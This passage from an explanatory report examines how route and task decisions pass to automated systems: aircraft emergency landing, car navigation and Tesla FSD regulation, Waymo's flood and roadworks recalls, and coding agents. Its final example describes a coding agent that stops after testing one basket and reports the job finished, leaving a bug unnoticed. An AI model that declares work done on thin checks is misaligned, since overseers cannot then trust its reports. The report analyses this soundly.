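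The closest airliner equivalent to Autoland is DragonFly, which an Airbus subsidiary tested on an A350-1000. Airbus (2023) reported that, during a simulated crew incapacitation, DragonFly generated a new flight path that accounted for terrain, weather and flight zones, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. Airbus presented it as a demonstrator for judging whether such systems were feasible and worth pursuing, not as a product. Aerospace Testing International reported that the two-and-a-half-year project would end in March 2023.

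An airliner needs such a system less than a small aircraft with one pilot does, because a second pilot can normally take over. A pilot left to fly alone because a colleague is sick may find a ranked list of airports like NASA's more useful than a system that takes control. Automatic diversion is easier to justify if both pilots are unconscious, but the system would have to detect this reliably, and Autoland's only announcement of pilot incapacitation in actual use was wrong.

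## Navigation and driver assistance in cars with a human driver

Emergency Autoland picks a destination when nobody aboard can fly. Drivers, by contrast, began leaving route choice to software while still able to choose for themselves, first with dashboard satnavs and then with phone apps. The SAE levels exclude route choice because they cover only the dynamic driving task, and drivers used navigation software even in cars with no automation beyond cruise control. They could refuse an instruction by not turning the wheel. In some newer cars, the software that picks the road also makes the turn, so the driver has to act to refuse it.

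### How a router finds the cheapest road

A router, the part of a navigation program that finds routes, treats the road network as a graph. Junctions are points, the stretches of road between them are links, and each link has a weight, usually the expected time to drive it. The router searches for the chain of links with the lowest total weight.

The textbook method for finding the quickest route, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. The program keeps a list of the quickest known time to each junction. It removes the junction with the lowest time, checks whether going through it gives a quicker way to any neighbouring junction, and repeats. When the destination has the lowest time on the list, that time is final.

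Suppose a driver wants to go home and has three roads to choose from, each made of two links:

| Road | First link | Second link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, over a bridge | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Main road | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Motorway | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |

The program starts with the bridge, since 4 minutes is the lowest time on its list, and finds that home is 8 minutes further on. Neither of the other roads takes less than 12 minutes, so it picks the lane.

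Suppose a flood destroyed the bridge last winter, but the map still includes it. A correct graph would omit the lane's second link, and the program would pick the main road. In the program's outdated graph, the lane is five minutes faster, and the program picks it. The search contains no error, so a better search method would give the same answer.

Live traffic data can make this worse. Routers typically estimate delays from the phones and cars already on a road, and update travel times as conditions change. If a spilled load adds ten minutes to the main road, its total rises to 27 minutes and the motorway becomes the best road that exists. But the lane's calculated lead over the next-best route grows from five minutes to seven. Nobody is crossing the bridge, so no phone there can report a problem, and the program may assume the lane's usual speed.

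If a barrier blocks the bridge, the driver loses eight minutes, four in each direction, and then takes another road. Without a barrier, she has to see the gap in time to stop.

### Deaths on closed and missing roads

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into a creek in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google for negligence, claiming that he was following Google Maps and that the company knew of the collapse (Schoenbaum, Associated Press, 2023). According to the family's account in SAN's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*, he was driving home on a dark, rainy night, and the bridge had been gone for nine years.

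The court filing included emails from another Hickory resident, who had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the missing bridge. Google confirmed that November that it had received her report and was reviewing it, but the family alleges that Google did nothing more, Schoenbaum wrote. A Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company was reviewing the lawsuit. The family also sued the landowners, on the grounds that no signs or barriers warned drivers about the bridge.

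These were the family's allegations when it filed the suit, and no court had yet ruled on who was responsible. If they are true, the case meets all three conditions of the working test for a premature handover: the app chose the road, its map lacked the fact that mattered, and the driver could hardly have noticed in time. However, a resident had reported the missing fact two years earlier, so the failure was in getting her report into the map. A driver with an old paper map might have taken the same road, and a barrier would have protected either driver.

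Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, looked for patterns in detailed news reports of 158 catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and apps. Missing data about road characteristics contributed to at least 38 of the incidents, or over 24 per cent. Lin and colleagues recommended that designers take weather into account in routing, map the rules on how people may use a place, and improve spoken and visual instructions at complicated junctions.

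Bad instructions can be as dangerous as bad routes. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a device that treated a ferry crossing as a road, and a fatal accident in which a device announced "next road on the right" at a roundabout and the driver went onto a motorway exit. Drivers also make mistakes. A couple heading for the Danish ferry at Puttgarden, on the island of Fehmarn, mistyped the name and ended up in Puttgarten, on Rügen. As with the letter R at Cali, the program followed a destination that a person had entered, so the test's first question excludes this case.

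It is much harder to say how often drivers follow guidance they have reason to doubt. A collection of news reports about disasters cannot give a rate because it leaves out drivers who saw a "road closed" sign and ignored the app. The Hamburg problem in the pilot experiment had a comparison group, and suggests that even experts may overlook what a program leaves out. But it gives no figure for drivers, who have less training and can usually turn round.

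### Tesla's navigation chooses by default

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets and can follow a navigation route from start to finish. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout. The navigation software makes several choices of its own, depending on the market and the driver's settings. Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, from the Model S owner's manual, describes them:

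- **Destination:** On weekday mornings the car can set a route from home to work, and later in the day from work to home. If the driver's calendar has an appointment within two hours, the car suggests that address instead. Anything the driver enters overrides the prediction.
- **Route:** The screen shows up to three routes. If the driver doesn't select one before a timer runs out, the car takes the fastest.
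- **Changes on the way:** When traffic builds up, the car can switch to another route unless the driver taps a notification to decline. She can set how many minutes a new route must save.
- **Charging:** The car adds charging stops if it needs them, and tries to find another charger if one on the route fails.

A navigation system that chooses the fastest route when the timer runs out is at step 6 on the ten-step scale. If the system guesses that a driver is going to work when she is going to the dentist, the mistake is usually harmless because she will see the wrong destination on the screen before she leaves. A route change during the trip is harder for her to judge because she is driving when it appears.

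Someone outside the car can also change its destination. On 15 November 2025, a man driving a Model Y from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, developed severe chest pain and phoned his son, who was also an authorised user of the car. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) reports that the son remotely redirected the car to the nearest hospital with FSD switched on and alerted the staff there. Tesla says physicians later confirmed this had likely helped save the man's life.

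A person chose the hospital in this case, whereas Autoland itself picked the airport near Denver. FSD drove there under the nominal supervision of a man who may have been having a heart attack. If he had lost consciousness, the system should have warned him and then stopped the car, as it is designed to do when a driver stops paying attention. Tesla advises anyone with such symptoms to pull over and call 911. The rescue is a good argument for letting relatives change a destination, but it is weak evidence that a Level 2 car can serve as an ambulance.

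### Routing inside the driving network

A conventional router passes a finished route to the driver or the driving software. If the car's cameras then detect a barrier across the road, the router's graph doesn't change. Tesla tried to fix this in late 2025 with version 14.1 of FSD. The release notes, which EVMagz reproduced, list the addition of "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" to handle blocked roads and detours in real time. A neural network is a program that learns from examples, here mostly of human driving, instead of following rules written by engineers.

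The same update let the driver choose whether to arrive in a car park, on the street, in a driveway, in a garage or at the kerb. If she doesn't choose, a "reasoning model" picks a default.

In the three-road example, a car that could use its cameras this way might recognise a barrier at the bridge and turn back towards the main road without help. This would be better than a router that keeps directing the driver to the bridge. But the cameras can detect a closure only once the car is close to it, so they would not prevent the eight-minute detour, and an unlit gap with no barrier would be much harder to detect. The release notes also leave out how the network resolves conflicts between the map's route and what the cameras detect.

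### Wrong turns, missed exits and a late swerve

Tesla published its safety evidence on the *Article 39* dashboard to win approval in Europe. The dashboard reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. Cars using FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to FSD's performance.

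Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data separate motorways from smaller roads but don't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers tend to switch FSD on for easy trips and take over for difficult ones, it will look safer than it is. The company describes the results as associations, not proof of cause.

The eight studies in Tesla's summary cover subjects such as collisions, emergency braking, lane changes, tiredness and speed. None measures whether the car chose a sensible route, so a car could do well in all of them while driving safely in the wrong direction. One study tested the car on more than 230,000 encounters with features such as crossings and roundabouts in six European cities and reported a pass rate above 99 per cent, but testers had fixed the routes in advance.

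Tesla owners often complain about navigation. In Teslarati's *Tesla's Navigation Nightmare*, written as version 14.3.4 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) reached cars in 2026, a regular FSD user reports that navigation is the most common reason he takes over. Other owners describe wrong turns, missed exits, trips along local roads when a motorway would be quicker, and arrivals at the back entrance of a building. The article attributes the errors to Tesla's use of several map sources that sometimes conflict, and adds that Tesla has begun surveying owners about navigation errors. It gives no count of errors or trips, so it doesn't show how often these mistakes occur.

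Choosing local roads over a quicker motorway is a route error, as is heading for the wrong side of a building. A missed exit may be a control error if the route was right and the car failed to follow it. The two kinds of error differ in how they are fixed and how dangerous they are. A poor route mostly wastes time, and better maps or route scoring could fix it. A control error can run the car off the road within seconds.

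That nearly happened to the editor of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch* describes a Sunday night on an empty motorway in Quebec, with FSD version 14.3.6 driving at 110 km/h. As the car passed under the sign for exit 217, it signalled right and began to pull towards a ramp it had already passed. The driver grabbed the wheel. Even if the planned route used that exit, the danger came from turning too late, so this was a control error. The car should have continued to the next exit and let the router find another way.

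Some errors don't fit neatly into either group. In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla "Full Self Driving" V14 Still Can't Do* (2026), a retired NASA scientist who drove a Model Y for three months, mostly in rural Wisconsin, praised almost everything about FSD. But in Iron Mountain, Michigan, his car followed the correct route in the wrong lane, going straight on from a lane marked for right turns only. He suspects that the map had no record of the turn lane, although the arrow was painted on the road in front of the cameras. Better map data or better use of the cameras might have prevented the mistake.

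A count of drivers' interventions would mix all these errors together. It would also miss cases where a driver noticed a poor route but let the car continue because the delay was small. Electrek's editor points out that interventions can fall either because the software has improved or because drivers have stopped intervening, and that Tesla publishes nothing that would let outsiders tell which has happened.

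### Who starts a manoeuvre under UN Regulation 171

Many countries, including those of the EU, approve driver assistance systems under international rules that a United Nations body, the UNECE, administers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes manoeuvres by who starts them:

| Type of manoeuvre | What the driver does | What happens if she does nothing |
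|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it without a prompt from the system | The car doesn't start it |
| Driver-confirmed | Approves the system's proposal | The car doesn't start it |
| System-initiated | Receives notice, where possible at least 3 seconds ahead | The car goes ahead |

Under management by consent, the system carries out a manoeuvre only after the driver confirms it. A system-initiated manoeuvre is management by exception, because it goes ahead unless the driver stops it. In three seconds, a car travels about 42 metres at 50 km/h, or 108 metres at 130 km/h. Three seconds may be enough to look in the mirror and stop a lane change, but it is very little time to work out whether the new road leads where the driver wants to go.

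The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A lane change followed immediately by a turn can count as one manoeuvre, but turns far apart on a navigation route count separately. So a driver can confirm every turn without ever approving the whole route, much like a programmer who answers a coding agent's permission prompts one at a time.

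The regulation uses "navigating around an obstruction" in a similarly narrow sense, to mean passing a parked van, a slow cyclist or roadworks in the lane. Choosing another route because the whole road is closed is a strategic decision, and UNECE has no separate category for it. The car would carry out the detour as a series of ordinary turns.

The original version of UN R171, in force since September 2024, left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. A first set of amendments introduced provisions for these manoeuvres and for systems that don't always require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. UNECE's members adopted a second set in June 2026, according to the same site's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. This set extended system-initiated manoeuvres beyond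 motorways. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

In January, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). This answer explains why the rules changed so often, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway also worried that the new freedoms brought driver assistance too close to automated driving.

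The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that a camera can check where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. This limitation is also acknowledged in the regulation's introduction.

### What the European approvals allow

Tesla asked for more than the first amendments allowed. Its *Article 39* dashboard, named after an EU procedure for technology that existing rules don't accommodate, lists five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres on motorways and on other roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel, if a camera can monitor the driver. A third would let FSD start manoeuvres while it is warning the driver to pay attention, which the original regulation forbids. The other two concern hard cornering and driving above the speed limit to match traffic.

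To support the exemption on warnings, Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, though that is nearly 13 million.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026, initially for the Netherlands only. RDW says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), the approval covers motorways, city streets, roundabouts and complex junctions, whereas Ford's and BMW's hands-off approvals are for motorways.

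RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs and independently checked Tesla's data. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, an average of 600 kilometres each, "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but fatal crashes are so rare that an ordinary fleet would probably have none over 24 million kilometres. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so the North American collision rates and reports of wrong turns may not apply in Europe.

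In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to change the system's speed margin. FSD in Europe may now exceed the speed limit by 10 per cent instead of 50, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers FSD's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

Other countries can accept the Dutch approval individually before the EU votes on it. Shahan (2026) reported in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had done so by mid-June, though Tesla still had tests to pass in Belgium. By 25 November, 12 of the 27 member states backed the system, three fewer than it needed, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that the EU may vote on 15 December on the system, now named "Tesla Assisted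 Driving".

### Checking a route that keeps changing

A supervising driver can check most manoeuvres by looking through the windscreen, for example to see whether the next lane is empty or the traffic light is red. But she has to rely on the map or on what she already knows to judge whether the car should be turning, because that depends on roads she can't see.

A driver has to take her eyes off the road to look at the map. Under the original UN regulation, the dashboard and instrument panel don't count as places a driver needs to look, and above 10 km/h the driver-assistance system must warn her after at most five seconds of looking away. The rule is sensible for preventing crashes, but comparing two routes properly, with their closures and arrival times, can easily take longer than five seconds. Making the driver supervise the manoeuvres more strictly therefore gives her less chance to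 supervise the route. A passenger could compare the routes instead, or the driver could stop to do it.

Suppose the driver in the three-road example has chosen the main road, and just as she sets off the car switches to the lane because of the spilled load. A notification that the new route saves 15 minutes would help her less than knowing that no other car had crossed the bridge for months, which would make her doubt the calculation. Companies that collect traffic data from phones may be able to work this out, although a quiet lane can also be usable.

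Tesla notifies the driver when navigation changes a route to avoid a closed road, and she can check the closure against signs or local radio. The version 14.1 release notes mention no equivalent explanation when the driving network makes a detour because of something the cameras detected. With a conventional router, engineers can list the weights assigned to both roads afterwards and find the wrong one, but a learned network usually has no such list to inspect.

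A driver's local knowledge is the best check on the navigation's route, but it works only on roads the driver knows. The FSD user at Teslarati knew which exit he wanted on his way home, so he asked the car's voice assistant, Grok, to take him that way, and it added a waypoint to force the route. When he later removed the waypoint, the navigation recalculated and took him a longer way home. Like any driver of a Level 2 car, he could still have taken the wheel and driven to the exit himself, but on an unfamiliar road he would have had no reason to.

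## A driverless taxi that entered a flooded road

A driver supervising a Level 2 car can take the wheel if the route looks wrong, but nobody can do this in the cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On 20 April 2026 one of its taxis drove into flood water in San Antonio, Texas, and the water carried it into a creek. The car was empty, and no one was injured.

In the lawsuit over the collapsed bridge in North Carolina, the alleged fault was an out-of-date map. The San Antonio car had better information, because its sensors detected the water before it drove in.

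### What the car detected and what it did

Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The flood then washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026).

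Waymo said that on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. The whole driverless fleet had this defect, so the recall covered 3,791 cars. None of them had to visit a garage because Waymo can update their software over the air, as Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) explains.

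The car's perception worked at least in part. Its clearest failure was the tactical decision to slow rather than stop. The Next Web (2026) attributes this to software with no "hard-stop condition" for water in the car's path, but Waymo left the cause field on the form blank. Its engineers may have had a reason to make stopping rare on fast roads, where a stationary car could be hit from behind.

Stopping would probably have saved the car, but it would have left it standing in a 40 mph lane beside flood water. The strategic questions were whether the car should have taken that road and whether Waymo should have been running cars there in such weather. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, both with a "Considerable" threat tag. If forecasters issued them early enough, Waymo's staff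 may have had good reason to keep cars off such roads before this one reached the water.

### Who chooses the route when nobody drives

In SAE International's terms, Waymo is the dispatching company for its own fleet. It also builds the driving system, so it controls almost everything except the passenger's choice of destination.

| Decision | Who makes it | On 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Where, when and in what weather the cars may run | Waymo's staff, who set the operational design domain | Cars were running on a day with flash flood warnings |
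| Destination | The passenger, or Waymo if the car is empty | There was no passenger |
| Which roads to take | Waymo's routing software | The route included a 40 mph road that had flooded |
| How to respond to a hazard | The driving software, sometimes with advice from remote staff | The car slowed and continued |

The taxi had no passenger who might have seen the water and demanded a stop, and remote staff have less control than many people assume. After a storm in Atlanta in May, a passenger named Knudsen told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that an agent had manually reversed her taxi out of trouble. A Waymo spokesperson replied that nobody can drive the cars remotely, and that the company's response team "can suggest maneuvers" and give the car context.

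If that is right, the roles are the reverse of those at step 4 of the ten-step scale, where a computer recommends and a person decides. Here a person recommends and the software carries out the manoeuvre, which protects the car if a remote worker misjudges a gap on a video screen. It also means the people who could best overrule a bad route do so before the trip, when they decide which roads the software may use and in what conditions.

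Waymo had long recognised weather as one of those conditions. Waymo (2019) cited a government estimate that weather contributes to 21 per cent of US crashes, and Waymo (2022) described using its weather research to inform its operational design domains. The company could foresee that heavy rain would sometimes make a normal road impassable, even if it could hardly have foreseen the depth of the water on one San Antonio road.

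### Taking roads away from the fleet

On the day of the accident, Waymo limited its cars' access to higher-speed roads at times and in places where flash floods might occur, according to a company statement reported in TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. It did this partly through weather-related operating controls and partly by changing the cars' maps.

In the earlier example of three roads home, this would be like removing the lane over the bridge from the graph whenever heavy rain was likely. The router would still pick the quickest remaining road. People had therefore taken back part of the strategic choice for 3,791 cars at once without approving each route. Airline staff do something similar when they tell their planning software which areas to avoid.

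The interim remedy did not change what a car would do if it met deep water on a fast road anyway. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May, the agency replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not described the remedy and had to file an amended report.

Under the working test, the handover in San Antonio looks premature for that kind of road in that kind of weather. The software chose the road and gave too little weight to its sensors' evidence of the danger. Nobody was in the car to correct it, and Waymo does not mention any intervention by remote staff in its account.

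Many human drivers would have turned round at the edge of the water, but plenty drive in as the taxi did, and they have passengers. The US National Weather Service says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into hazardous flood water. The case against handing route choice to the machine is that Waymo had a safer option than either a human driver or the software. It could keep the car off the road until the rain stopped, and it began doing so within hours.

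### Atlanta, thirty days later

The restrictions depended on predictions of where floods were likely. On 20 May, during storms in Atlanta, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road and got stuck. By the next day Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without it since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

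Waymo told AJC that its flood measures were in place, but that the storm was rapid and unpredicted, and the flooding began before the authorities had sent a flash flood advisory. It added that official alerts were only one of its inputs. The interim remedy worked only when a forecast came before the flooding, so it was brittle in much the same way as the 1994 flight-planning program, which treated a forecast as certain. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main.

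Knudsen also said that her taxi first got stuck during that storm when it tried to pull over for safety and went into a flooded church car park. Pulling over can be unsafe in a flood because the nearest place off the road may be the lowest.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta before the end of May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that this was premature. She argued that drivers must show they can handle ordinary road conditions to get a licence, and that Waymo should have to show its cars can handle bad weather and emergencies. Her firm has an obvious interest in such cases, and an ordinary driving test seldom includes a flooded road. But her proposal makes more sense for a fleet than for people, because a test of Waymo's software reveals something about thousands of cars.

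San Antonio waited much longer for the service to return. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), it resumed in September after Waymo adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated the software to detect flood water better and to adjust the car's navigation. The service opened to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

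These changes go further than the interim remedy because they affect how the car perceives its surroundings and chooses roads, as well as when and where the service runs. It is unclear from the public description whether a car that detects deep water on a fast road now always stops.

On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Several Waymo taxis could not get through the flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). A car stuck in traffic is much better than one in a creek, but a car that stops at the water's edge can block an ambulance, and the only way to prevent that is to choose another street before the car gets there.

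Waymo has one advantage here over a phone's navigation app. If one of its cars detects flooding, nearby cars can change their routes, Motor1 reports. But the first car to reach the water still has to detect it and respond correctly.

### Closed ramps, dark signals and police officers

Roadworks have caused Waymo more repeated trouble than floods have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen occasions on which its cars entered motorway construction zones in April and May 2026:

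- **Phoenix, 11 and 19 April:** Six cars drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into the works. The works were planned in advance.
- **San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May:** Seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

The Phoenix entries were partly route errors, because the routes used ramps that highway staff had already arranged to close. Checking a list of planned closures before each trip could have prevented them, even if the cars had misread every sign. The Bay Area entries were mainly tactical errors. Waymo said that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

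Waymo took its cars off motorways, began updating their software on 16 June and resumed motorway trips on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and made remote staff better able to help.

Despite these measures, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and another three times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It issued another recall, for 4,488 cars, and had no final remedy when Rivers wrote on 30 November.

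California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways from 11 November without waiting for a collision, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars repeatedly entered active roadworks (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then left motorways in all its markets, the second time that year it had halted such trips in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

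As with the floods, people responded by limiting which roads the software could choose. Avoiding motorways brings other risks, because these trips pass more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and motorways have fewer deaths per mile than most other roads. The ban clearly benefits the road workers behind the cones, but nobody has published an estimate of whether it makes Californians safer overall.

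Two other recalls concerned tactical decisions on otherwise sound routes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a November 2026 recall dealt with junctions where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A better route might have avoided some of these encounters, but the basic fault was in how the cars responded to people's signals.

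A power cut in December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco exposed a weakness in the human backup for driverless cars. Traffic lights went out along major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A support team large enough for a normal day can be far too small when one event causes hundreds of cars to need help at once, and sending more cars into the blacked-out area adds to the queue of requests.

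### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes alongside the November recalls. Miami Herald (2026) reported that the company also calculated, from 170 million driverless miles, that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That is about 92 per cent fewer such crashes.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explained the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the driverless cars' crashes by severity and type, divided by the miles driven, and compared these rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, based largely on police reports. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85 per cent lower than the human estimate. The comparison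 is more reliable for serious crashes than for minor ones, because human drivers don't report every minor crash.

Even allowing for the company's interest in the result, a difference this large is good evidence that the software is better than people at the most common dangerous parts of driving, such as noticing a pedestrian or giving way at a junction. The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 170 million miles of average driving would involve about two deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have no deaths over that distance roughly 13 per cent of the time.

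Crash rates also leave out most of the events in this section. The San Antonio car had no one aboard, so its accident did not add to the injury count. Waymo reported no collisions from the eleven closed-lane entries in the autumn, so they would not have changed its crash rate either. California's regulators and Waymo's statisticians could both be right, since the regulators were judging what might happen to a road crew, while the statisticians were counting past crashes and injuries.

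### When every car makes the same mistake

Different human drivers make different mistakes. Waymo's cars run closely related software, so if one mishandles a situation, all of them may, and an average can hide this shared weakness.

Suppose that in each storm 100 human drivers come to a flooded road, and each has a 1 per cent chance of driving in. On average, one car per storm ends up in the water. The average is the same for 100 taxis whose shared software keeps them all out of the water in 99 storms out of 100 and sends them all in during the other.

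After 50 storms, the human drivers would have driven about 50 cars into the water, but there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.99^50) that the taxis would have driven in none. In that case, anyone comparing the two records would probably conclude that the taxis were perfect, although their long-run average was no better. The taxis' bad storm would also be much worse for the city, whose rescuers might cope with one stranded car but not with 100.

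Real fleets fall between these extremes, because cars reach a hazard at different times and can warn one another. Even so, twelve of the thirteen construction-zone entries that Waymo listed in the spring happened on two days. Human drivers also follow each other past badly placed cones, so the roadworks, rather than the software, may explain some of this clustering.

In May Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. At that rate, a fault that occurs on one trip in a million will appear about once every two weeks, but a test programme of a few hundred thousand trips could easily miss it.

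Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo (2023) presents learning from events across the fleet as a strength of its system, and the flood restrictions reached all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the accident. No government could change the habits of that many human drivers in a day. But a flawed correction also reaches every car. Every car capable of driverless operation had the construction-zone software by 29 June, so they all had whatever weakness remained when the closed-lane entries resumed in October.

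Counting crashes per mile can't show how common that weakness is. A better measure would be how often the cars entered a flooded road or closed lane when they came to one. Eleven entries would be alarming if the cars had come to 50 closures that autumn, and much less so if they had come to 50,000. Waymo's recall reports give the number of entries but not the number of closures.

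## Who decides what when people work with coding agents

A Waymo passenger names a destination, and the company's software chooses the route. A programmer can similarly describe the result she wants and let a coding agent decide how to produce it. She can also choose the whole approach herself and have the agent only write the code. Coding agents produce a written record of each session, so researchers can identify who made each decision and count the results.

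### From finishing a line to planning a repair

The first widely used AI coding tools completed code by suggesting the next few words or lines at the cursor, which the programmer could accept or ignore. The programmer had already picked the file, the function and the approach, so the tool, like cruise control, did not choose the route.

Chat assistants added advice about the route. A programmer can ask why customers are paying tax twice and get an explanation and a suggested fix, but she still has to paste in the new code, run it and deal with any errors. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) groups chat and code completion together as "copilots" because the developer stays in command.

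A coding agent needs only a written description of the task and can try again by itself if something fails. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, people with a copilot always ran the code themselves, while people with an agent tended to rely on it to run the code and explain the changes.

When a coding agent tries again after a failed repair, it starts choosing routes. It can patch the repair, switch to a different one, or conclude that the failing test is out of date. With code completion, the programmer sees the error and makes that choice. An agent that runs its own tests gets the error first, and may be well into a second approach before the programmer knows that the first one failed.

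Some agents also have a planning mode, which ends with a request for plan approval.

### One session, decision by decision

Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), its researchers sort the decisions in a coding session into two kinds:

- **Planning decisions** settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done.
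- **Execution decisions** settle which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run.

Planning corresponds roughly to the strategic level of driving or flying, but it also includes deciding what will count as a finished repair. A driver doesn't have to make a similar decision because she can see when she has arrived.

In the example of the online shop that charges some customers tax twice, the programmer tells the agent to stop the double charge without changing the prices on the product pages. The agent reads the checkout code and finds that a discount routine calls the tax function a second time. It offers either to delete the second call or to change the function so that it skips baskets it has already taxed. The programmer chooses the deletion and asks for a new test in the existing test file. The agent makes the edit, tests one discounted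 basket, gets the right total and reports that the job is finished.

| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the double charge | Planning | Programmer |
| Leave the product pages alone | Planning | Programmer |
| Delete the second call instead of changing the function | Planning | Programmer, from the agent's two options |
| Stop once one discounted basket gives the right total | Planning | Agent |
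| Which files to read | Execution | Agent |
| How to write the edit | Execution | Agent |
| Which existing tests to run | Execution | Agent |
| What to put in the test basket | Execution | Agent |
| Where to put the new test | Execution | Programmer |

The programmer made three of the four planning decisions (75 per cent) and one of the five execution decisions (20 per cent). If orders from abroad skip the first tax calculation and rely on the second, those customers would pay no tax after the deletion. She chose to delete the call, but the mistake would go unnoticed because the agent decided to stop after one basket. Counting decisions gives the decision to stop the same weight as the choice of test file.

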